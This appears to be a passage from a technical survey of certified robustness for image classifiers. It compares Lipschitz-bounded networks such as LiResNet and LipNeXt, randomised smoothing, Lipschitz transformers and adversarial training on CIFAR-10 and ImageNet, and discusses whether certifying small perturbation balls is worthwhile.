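On ImageNet, the network reached 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255, the first deterministic result on this dataset according to Hu, Zou and colleagues. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. However, this radius is less demanding than on CIFAR-10 because an ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by less than a tenth of a step, compared with two thirds on CIFAR-10. Matching that change on ImageNet would take a radius of ε = 1.

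Datasets with many classes remained difficult even with EMMA. On subsets of ImageNet with ε = 1, going from 100 classes to all 1,000 lowered the accuracy of an ordinary LiResNet by 10%, but it lowered both the clean and the certified accuracy of the robust one by 30%. A robust network has to keep regions with different labels at least 2ε apart, and with more classes there are more boundaries to keep away from the images.

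### More capacity and generated images

The LiResNet for CIFAR-10 had 49 million parameters and still could not fit its training set. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, treated this underfitting as the main problem and tested remedies one at a time. They started from 70.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with generated training images already included:

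- Eight large fully connected layers near the end of the network raised it to 73.4%. In ordinary training, such layers tend to overfit, but the Lipschitz bound limits this.
- Making the existing fully connected layers before them orthogonal raised it to 74.5%.
- Replacing the eight added layers with orthogonal ones raised it to 75.6%. Each of these orthogonalises I + V, where V is the trained matrix, so that it starts close to a layer that passes its input on unchanged.
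- Better generated images, and more of them in each batch, raised it to 78.1%.

Modules that mix distant parts of the image, as attention does, added at most 0.3 points.

The orthogonal fully connected layers use the Cholesky decomposition, which gives the same result as the Gram–Schmidt process, while the convolutions keep their norms in the loss. Hu, Leino and colleagues attribute this division to power iteration, which needs more passes to give a reliable gradient for large matrices than for small kernels. Leaving the norms of the fully connected layers in the loss as well gave 77.0% instead of 78.1%. AOL and SLL layers gave 75.4% and 75.6%, so fixing the norms by construction is not always an improvement.

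A comparison by Lai and colleagues, which *LipNeXt* reproduces, supports the same conclusion for whole networks. In training with generated images, seven ways of controlling the norms gave certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10. BRO gave the highest accuracy, and keeping the norms in the loss gave 78.1%.

The generated images had a much larger effect. A diffusion model, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, produced them along with their labels. The final network reached 78.1% with three generated images for every real one, 75.4% with generated images alone, and 69.2% with real images alone. Hu, Leino and colleagues suggest that the generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. Real datasets contain outliers and images close to a class boundary, and fitting these uses up capacity without making the network more robust.

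The pipeline used a classifier pre-trained on 940 million outside photographs to discard the 20% of generated images with the least plausible labels. This filter added about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and just over one point on CIFAR-100, so most of the gain does not depend on it.

### LipNeXt

Kai Hu and Matt Fredrikson, who worked on both of these networks, returned to fixed norms with *LipNeXt* in January 2026. It contains no convolutions, so manifold optimisation can train all the large matrices. Each block works as follows:

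1. Add a learned value to each position in the image, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of the four directions, wrapping around at the edges, and leave the rest in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

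The shifts only move values around, so they preserve length. The orthogonal matrices also preserve length, and the absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1. If the absolute value were applied to only half of the channels, the activation would be equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after. Without the shifts, a block cannot combine information from different pixels, and removing them lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

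*LipNeXt* justifies the shifts by a theorem about single-channel convolutions with wrap-around edges. The theorem states that such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. The published proof has a gap, and the statement fails for kernels as wide as the image. For example, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserve length on a ring of three pixels. The theorem holds for kernels no wider than half the image. To preserve length, such a kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If it had two or more nonzero entries, some shift would make only the first and last of them overlap, and their product is not zero.

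The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent at ε = 36/255, with and without generated training images. BRONet is a 2025 network with BRO layers. The figures come from the papers on each network, except that those for BRONet, SLL and the LiResNet with dense layers trained on real images come from *LipNeXt*. (The last of these is slightly above the 69.2% in the original paper.)

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified | Clean, generated images added | Certified, generated images added |
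|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo Net (2021) | 2 million | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 49 million | 81.3 | 66.9 | 82.1 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet with dense layers | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 87.0 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | – | – |
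| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 88.2 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | – | – | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 86 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LiResNet with dense layers | 83 million | – | – | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

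On CIFAR-10, generated images gave the largest gains, adding 6 to 8 points to the three newest designs. Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger added 2.0 points. The three designs differ by only 1.4 points at similar sizes (64 to 83 million parameters). Method mattered more on Tiny-ImageNet, where a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 32.0% certified accuracy and a BRONet with 75 million reached 29.0%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many images as the last.

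LipNeXt does not lead at every radius. At ε = 108/255 on CIFAR-10, without generated images, AOL certified 49.0% and SLL 47.1%, while the better of the two LipNeXt networks reached 45.9%. But the clean accuracy of both older networks was at least eight points lower.

The claimed gain of up to 8 points in certified accuracy on ImageNet is at ε = 1, where LipNeXt reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. But that LipNeXt model has 2 billion parameters, while LiResNet has 51 million, according to *LipNeXt*. At ε = 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when both train on real images, but by only half a point when BRONet also trains on generated ones.

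An experiment on 400 of the ImageNet classes suggests that network size explains most of the 8-point difference. With ε = 1, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% with about 64 million parameters to 30.0% with 1 billion. If the same ratio held for all 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters would reach a certified accuracy of about 16%, roughly two points more than LiResNet. The new method's main contribution would then be that it can train networks this large. On the same type of machine, one epoch took 8.9 minutes for the network with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

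Part of this speed comes from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which LiResNet's training occasionally overflowed. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The certificates hold only for a network computed in exact arithmetic, and Murray gave counterexamples in which rounding makes them false. As of October 2026, LipNeXt's ImageNet figures appear to be the highest published for a deterministic method.

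### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies more images, but each certificate takes far more computation. If the noise added to the copies of the input is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the top two classes have probabilities p and q under it, the certified radius is

σ/2 · (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q)),

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate too. After the transformation by Ψ⁻¹, each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever network produced the votes. Averaging over noise does the work that norm control does in the other methods, so the base network needs no limit on its norms.

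The probabilities have no formula, however, so the method has to estimate them from samples. At the usual setting, it runs the network 100,000 times per image, and there is a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false. Because of the number of runs, researchers typically test smoothing on 500 ImageNet images, 1% of the validation set.

In 2021, Leino and colleagues reported that randomized smoothing reached 64.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4% for their GloRo Net. Smoothing took 36,845 seconds to certify the test set, while the GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds.

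Smoothing has also improved since then. The next table, from Hu, Leino and colleagues, gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The diffusion method, from 2022, uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying.

| Method | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original randomised smoothing (2019) | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
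| LiResNet with dense layers | 69.5 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 35.1 |

The deterministic network beats the original form of smoothing at every radius, but trails the diffusion method by about 10 points at ε = 0.25 and 13 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1 the two perform almost equally, although another smoothing method reached 39.8% at that radius.

LipNeXt has not closed this gap. Its largest CIFAR-10 network certifies 55.8% at ε = 108/255, or 0.42. The diffusion method certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5, so its lead at 0.42 must be at least 9.7 points. On ImageNet, Hu, Zou and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that smoothing certified more images than LiResNet at the same radius. They argued that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates can be unacceptable in security and finance, and that lowering it requires even more runs.

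### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

None of these image classifiers uses attention, the central operation in transformers. A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens, which stand for words or image patches. Attention multiplies the tokens by a weight matrix, then replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. The averaging weights are the softmax of inner products between tokens, so the input determines both the values in the average and their weights.

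A case with two tokens, each a single number, shows the consequence. Let the tokens be a and b, with all weight matrices equal to 1. The new value of the first token is the average of a and b, with weights proportional to exp(a·a) and exp(a·b). At a = 0 both weights are one half. If a rises slightly, the weight on b rises at a rate of b/4, and the output therefore changes at a rate of

1/2 + b²/4.

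For b = 10 this is 25.5, and for b = 100 it is about 2,500. It is unbounded in b, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, however small its weights are.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) states that dot-product attention is not globally Lipschitz on unbounded domains. A finite Lipschitz bound exists if the tokens cannot exceed a fixed size, but in the example it grows with the square of that size, so it may be too large to certify anything. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar problem because it divides by the spread of a token's values, which can be close to zero.

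Several replacements for attention have finite Lipschitz constants. One computes the weights from the squared distances between tokens instead of their inner products, but its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer, from 2023, uses a scaled cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the tokens. Hu, Zou and colleagues tested another Lipschitz form of attention on CIFAR-10 and reached a certified accuracy of 56.6%. Replacing attention with learned weights between positions that stay the same for every input raised this to 62.6%, and adding linear residual blocks raised it to 63.3%. LiResNet reached about 66%. Hu, Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to loose bounds on the attention layers, whereas power iteration gives the norm of a convolution almost exactly.

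*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) adapts ShiftViT, a vision transformer that shifts channels between positions instead of using attention. They report the best certified robustness among transformer-based networks, and found that training on the margin with a Lipschitz bound strongly regularises the network. *LipNeXt* also replaces attention with shifts, so the most successful designs use the layout of a transformer without attention.

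Work on language models has kept attention and limited the weights around it. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) limited the weight norms throughout training, not only at the start. Models trained with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a fixed spectral norm, performed as well as those trained with the usual AdamW and had a lower Lipschitz bound. A small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text, and one with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% on text from the internet. Both trained stably without layer normalisation or other common safeguards.

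A different construction starts from convex functions. If two points move downhill on a convex function in small enough steps, they never move further apart, so each step is a map with Lipschitz constant at most 1. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* builds its layers this way and studies which functions they can approximate. It cites a 2026 paper that builds a 1-Lipschitz attention layer from the same idea. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and see stabilising training as the main use of Lipschitz transformers.

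## How the guarantee relates to robustness under attack

Nobody can compute the true robust accuracy of a large network, but at any radius ε it lies between two figures that researchers can measure:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy.

Similarly, the certified radius of a single image is at most its distance to the decision boundary, which is at most the length of any perturbation that changes the prediction. Brau and colleagues describe attacks that look for the shortest such perturbation instead of searching a ball of fixed size. They also describe signed distance classifiers, whose score is designed to equal the distance to the decision boundary. For these classifiers, the certified radius equals the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation.

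### What fills the gap

A gap between certified and PGD accuracy can come from a loose bound, a weak attack or both. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Huang and colleagues, the gap was between 5 and 20 percentage points for nearly all networks trained for certified robustness.

Huang and colleagues trained a network to be easy to verify by combining adversarial training with a penalty on ReLUs that can switch within the ball. Its PGD accuracy was 52.4%, and alpha-beta-CROWN certified 51.1%, so PGD missed errors on at most 1.3% of the test images. If PGD is about as reliable on the other networks, most of the gap between their PGD and certified accuracy comes from loose bounds. But PGD may work unusually well on a network whose ReLUs rarely switch.

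A wide gap can make it impossible to rank two networks. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, a ReLU GloRo Net had a PGD accuracy of 68.9% and a certified accuracy of 50.1%. A network trained with CROWN-IBP, which uses interval and linear bounds, had 80.4% and 41.3%. The second network is better under attack and worse by certificates, and its true robust accuracy could be higher or lower than the first network's. (CROWN-IBP was designed for limits on the change to each pixel value, and Huang and colleagues kept its original settings, which may explain its weak certificates.)

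Testing only with weak attacks can greatly overstate a network's robustness. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) study catastrophic overfitting, a failure that affects adversarial training with single-step attacks. One such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, a network trained this way became robust to multi-step attacks at first, then lost almost all of this robustness about halfway through training, though it still withstood the single-step attack. With changes of up to 24/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks was zero by the third epoch.

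De Palma and colleagues therefore measure robustness with AutoAttack, now the usual standard. It combines two variants of PGD with an attack that searches for nearby boundary points and a random search that uses no gradients. Huang and colleagues used only PGD, with 100 steps of length ε/4, so AutoAttack might lower their figures somewhat.

### Adversarially trained networks without certificates

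Huang and colleagues also trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture in five ways, including ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. The table gives their results at ε = 36/255, with accuracies in per cent. The local bound is computed with the masks and averaged over images.

| Training method | Global bound | Local bound | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 billion | 480 million | 87.7 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
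| Adversarial training | 22,700 | 18,500 | 80.7 | 70.8 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 18,200 | 13,200 | 80.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 |
| BCP | 11.4 | 11.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Masks with the BCP loss | 7.9 | 6.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

Adversarial training lowered the global bound by a factor of about 67,000, although its loss contains no norms. The bound is still far too large to be useful. A certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of about 3,700 with a local bound of 18,500, compared with 1.3 with the masked network's bound of 6.7.

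Alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that does not rely on norm products, also certified 0% when Huang and colleagues ran it on an adversarially trained network with a slightly different layout. The network's size cannot fully explain this result, because the same verifier certified 51.1% on a network of that layout trained with the penalty on switching ReLUs.

The adversarially trained network may be robust even though its certified accuracy is zero. The table shows only that its true robust accuracy is between 0% and 70.8%, while the masked network's is between 54.3% and 64.8%. The adversarially trained network is the more robust of the two if PGD missed its errors on fewer than about 6% of the test images, and the less robust if PGD missed them on more than about 16%. PGD and the verifier agree closely on the easily verified network, which makes the first case more plausible but does not prove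 it.

For a user, the main difference is that most of the masked network's predictions come with a proof of robustness, while none of the adversarially trained network's do. Obtaining these proofs lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

Certified networks have improved greatly since 2021. LipNeXt, trained without generated images, has a certified accuracy of 73.2% at this radius. This is higher than the 72.3% that TRADES reached under attack, which is an upper limit on the TRADES network's robust accuracy. But LipNeXt has more than a hundred times as many parameters, so the comparison does not show that certified training has overtaken adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, on popular image benchmarks, the best accuracy under attack was often far above the best certified accuracy.

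### Adversarial training as a norm penalty near the data

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) explain why adversarial training lowers the norms. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, they prove that under certain conditions it is equivalent to penalising an operator norm at each training image.

The norm in question belongs to the network's matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian J(x). As long as no ReLU switches, a ReLU network is linear around x, and

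F(x + δ) = F(x) + J(x)·δ.

The Jacobian is the product of all the weight matrices, with the rows of switched-off neurons set to zero. Its norm is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small perturbation of x. A penalty on this norm gives the training objective

mean over the training images of [classification loss + (λ/2) · ‖J(x)‖²].

Power iteration can find ‖J(x)‖ without building the matrix. Multiplying a vector by J(x) takes a forward pass through the linearised network, and multiplying by its transpose takes a backward pass.

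A PGD attack does almost the same calculation as power iteration. Suppose the attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the change in the scores, ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖. In the linear region around x, this equals ‖Jδ‖, where J is the network's Jacobian at x. Its gradient points in the direction of JᵀJδ, which is also the next vector in power iteration. If the step is so long that the old δ is negligible, projecting the result back into the ε-ball rescales this vector to length ε.

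Let J be the example matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), let ε be 0.1 and start from δ = (0.1, 0). This changes the scores by 0.500. The gradient is (5, 4), and rescaling it to length ε gives δ = (0.078, 0.062), which changes the scores by 0.667. After one more step the change is 0.6708, which is ε times the spectral norm to four digits. These changes are the power iteration values from the earlier example, multiplied by 0.1.

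The equivalence holds under three conditions:

- The whole ball lies inside one linear region of the network.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity.
- The attack maximises the distance between the original and perturbed scores, instead of the cross-entropy.

The theorem also covers other norms on the inputs and outputs. For some of these, the operator norm is NP-hard to compute, for example when the limit is on the change to each pixel value and the output is measured by its Euclidean length. The attack and the penalty then use the same approximate iteration, which is not guaranteed to find the true operator norm.

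Standard adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. It uses cross-entropy and finite steps, and its perturbation balls usually span many linear regions. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately wherever the Jacobian changes little within the ball. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarially trained networks stay nearly linear out to the training radius, even in the direction of an attack. Networks trained without attacks do not, so the approximation is probably worse at the start of adversarial training.

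Experiments by Roth and colleagues support the link. They trained seven-layer convolutional networks using either adversarial training, the penalty on the Jacobian, or Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the layers' norms. They set the strength of each penalty to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty gave equal accuracy under attack, and both clearly lowered the Jacobian's singular values at test images. The penalty on the layers' norms hardly changed the accuracy under attack or the singular values, even with ten passes of power iteration instead of one. However, the networks used batch normalisation, which Tsuzuku and colleagues had already given as a reason why such penalties fail. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that include the batch normalisation multipliers in the norm.

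The analysis also suggests why training on single-step attacks protects poorly against multi-step ones. A single step corresponds to one pass of power iteration, which may end far from the direction that is stretched most.

### Why a small slope at the data gives no certificate

A penalty on J(x) acts only near the training images. Roth and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to inputs and counting how many ReLUs kept their state. Adversarial training made the ReLUs much more stable around test images but had no effect around random points of the input space. A bound on the weights' norms limits the network's slope in both places.

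Limiting the slope everywhere can be unnecessarily strict. Roth and colleagues consider an ideal robust classifier whose scores are almost constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. Attacks on real images would fail, but the sharp transitions would make the global Lipschitz constant enormous. But a global bound automatically holds for new images, which a small slope at the training images can't guarantee anything about.

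The Jacobian also differs from the norm product in treating all layers together. The earlier pair of matrices that undo each other's stretching has a norm product of 9, but their combined Jacobian has norm 1. Adversarial training creates no pressure to change such a pair, while a loss that contains the norm product would push both norms down. These factors multiply over the layers, so the norm product can stay at about 20,000 in a network that attacks seldom fool.

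A certificate requires an upper bound on the slope throughout the ball around a test image. Even the exact value of ‖J(x)‖ at the image is not enough, because it gives the slope only at that point, and the slope can rise as soon as a ReLU switches. An attack does not establish the bound either, because it tests only a few points in the ball.

### Certified training judged by attacks

De Palma and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether training for certificates can make a network more robust to attacks. They limited the largest change to any input value, a measure of distance written ℓ∞, and used box propagation (IBP) instead of spectral norms. Pure IBP training minimises the cross-entropy on the worst-case scores that the boxes allow. A mixed method, Exp-IBP, minimises

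(loss under attack)^(1−α) · (loss from the boxes)^α,

where α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure IBP. Earlier papers had chosen α to maximise certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues chose it to maximise accuracy under AutoAttack.

They also introduced ForwAbs, a penalty much closer to an explicit norm penalty. It starts from a vector with 2ε in every entry, multiplies it by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn, and sums the entries of the result. For the example matrix and ε = 0.1, the vector (0.2, 0.2) becomes (0.6, 1.8), and the penalty is 2.4. No entry of the final vector can exceed 2ε times the product of the layers' operator norms for ℓ∞, which are their largest row sums of absolute weights. The penalty does not depend on the image and takes one pass through the network to compute.

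The table gives results for a seven-layer convolutional network trained for 160 epochs. Each cell shows accuracy under AutoAttack, then certified accuracy from box propagation, both in per cent and averaged over five runs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with 5 and 10 attack steps. N-FGSM is a single-step method that adds noise to delay catastrophic overfitting. ForwAbs here is N-FGSM plus the penalty.

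| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8 / 0 | 7.1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.0 / 0 |
| ForwAbs | 37.9 / 0 | 17.6 / 0 | 14.4 / 0.5 | 4.3 / 0 |
| PGD-5 | 37.3 / 0 | 18.2 / 0 | 11.5 / 0 | 5.5 / 0 |
| PGD-10 | 40.1 / 0 | 21.1 / 0 | 15.1 / 0 | 6.2 / 0 |
| Pure IBP | 29.4 / 29.0 | 21.7 / 21.6 | 16.7 / 16.6 | 3.8 / 3.7 |

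On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, pure IBP withstood attacks better than PGD-10, although its training uses no attacks. Its 1.6-point lead exceeds the uncertainty over the five runs. At 16/255 it led by only 0.6 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. At 8/255, the usual radius for attack tests, it was almost 11 points behind. It also trailed on CIFAR-100, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes.

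The wins therefore occur only on an easy dataset with very large perturbations, where every method does badly. Pure IBP reached 16.7%, not much more than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. However, the IBP networks' AutoAttack and certified accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point, so their true robust accuracy on the test images is known to within that margin. The PGD-10 network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere between 0% and 40.1%.

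The ForwAbs results suggest that a simple penalty on the weights can stabilise adversarial training. At a radius of 24/255, ForwAbs raised the accuracy of N-FGSM from 0.2% to 14.4%. On a deeper residual network trained for 30 epochs, ForwAbs and Exp-IBP both beat PGD-5 at the same radius and took less time per epoch. Neither method improved on multi-step training for CIFAR-100.

Depth limits this approach. At the start of training, the loss computed from the interval bounds was more than ten billion times larger on the deeper residual network than on the seven-layer one, so pure interval bound propagation (IBP) could not train the deeper network in that setting. All these methods bound individual values, so the results are only indirect evidence about training with Euclidean norms.

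### Converting between distances

Most attack tests on CIFAR-10 allow each colour value to change by up to 8/255. Most certificates based on spectral norms cover a very different set of perturbations, those with a Euclidean length of at most 36/255.

Changing all 3,072 values by the same amount t gives a perturbation of Euclidean length t·√3072, or about 55.4·t. A Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 therefore contains every perturbation that changes each value by at most 0.65/255, but not every larger one. A perturbation can also change only one value, so a limit of 8/255 per value covers all perturbations only up to a Euclidean length of 8/255. The table shows what a CIFAR-10 certificate of each kind guarantees.

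| Certificate | Guaranteed Euclidean radius | Guaranteed change per value |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 36/255 | 36/255 | 0.65/255 |
| Euclidean, 108/255 | 108/255 | 1.9/255 |
| Euclidean, 1 | 255/255 | 4.6/255 |
| Per value, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

To cover the usual attack test, a Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 443/255, or 1.74, which is about twelve times the usual 36/255. The distances Huster and colleagues measured between images would allow a radius this large for most of CIFAR-10. Current networks are far from achieving it. The LiResNet with dense layers certifies 35.1% of the test images at a radius of 1.

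Subtracting a certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 36/255 from an attack accuracy at 8/255 per value is therefore meaningless, but some of the networks above can be compared at the same distance measure and radius. At Euclidean radius 36/255, the best certified accuracy in Huang and colleagues' comparison was 60.7%, and TRADES reached 72.3% under PGD. At 8/255 per value, De Palma and colleagues' pure IBP network had a certified accuracy of 29.0%, and the PGD-10 network reached 40.1% under AutoAttack. Both differences were 11 to 12 points, but the attack accuracies are only upper limits on true robust accuracy.

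### Is certifying small balls worthwhile?

Even a perfect certificate would cover only perturbations inside its ball, and practitioners have been slow to adopt certified networks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) acknowledge both points in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* and answer the main objections to certification. (ℓp stands for the p-norms, such as Euclidean distance.) Several of them developed GloRo Nets and LiResNet, so they are not neutral.

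Critics often object that the ball is the wrong model of an attacker, since real attackers can make larger changes than it allows but rarely control every pixel. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to tiny perturbations is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They add that methods for balls can extend to other changes, such as rotations with a bounded angle. A formal definition of "looks the same to a person" may be impossible, and a second network that judged similarity could also be fooled.

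This is a good argument that small-ball robustness is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Their own examples of real attacks include patterned glasses that fool face recognition and stickers that make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign. Such changes are usually far larger than the balls within which current networks can be certified.

Others doubt that a classifier's robustness matters much when the classifier is only one part of a larger system. Mangal and colleagues point to research on vision-based control systems, where more accurate perception led to stronger safety guarantees for the whole system. Networks trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. This evidence is indirect, because a correlation between accuracy and robustness does not show that raising robustness makes the system safer.

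Mangal and colleagues argue that larger models and more data may not make networks robust to attack without special training, because attackers construct inputs that natural data almost never contains, and better performance on natural data need not help with those inputs. They note that the largest models of 2023 were still vulnerable, including language models whose safety training an attacker could defeat by adding a string of nonsense to the request.

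Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy on unperturbed inputs is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack that stays within ε. This is because every input that is certified and correctly classified stays correctly classified after any allowed perturbation. The result addresses a more technical objection, that a certificate is local and so seems to guarantee little about the network as a whole. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label does not change within ε of an input. According to Huster and colleagues' measurements, most CIFAR-10 images easily meet the first assumption, since 2ε is only 0.28.

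The theorem concerns the average over all possible inputs, but researchers measure certified accuracy on a sample. Mangal and colleagues connect the two with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 10,000 test images that played no part in training or choosing the network, the true certified accuracy is at most about 1.2 points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. PGD accuracy has the same sampling error and also covers only the attack used in the test.

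A certificate can also protect a prediction when the input has already been altered. If an attack changed an image by at most ε to produce x′, and the network's answer at x′ is certified for all images within ε, then the original image must get the same answer. The user can check this without seeing the original.

Certifying a network only after training can be slow and inconclusive. Mangal and colleagues report that leading verifiers could take up to five minutes per input on a small adversarially trained residual network, and still settled at most 80% of the cases. They knew of no useful results for Euclidean perturbations on adversarially trained networks of that size. They therefore see most value in making certification part of training, particularly with Lipschitz bounds, which are fast enough to check every prediction the deployed network makes.

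The last objection is that certification lowers accuracy. Mangal and colleagues argue that the best-known theoretical conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from an example with overlapping classes, where identical inputs can have different correct labels. For classes at least 2ε apart, they rely on Leino's proof that a function can in principle be accurate and also be certified robust using only a global Lipschitz constant, but they concede that training may not find such a function. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the network trained with masks had a clean accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 87.7% after ordinary training, so accuracy and robustness did conflict for networks of that size.
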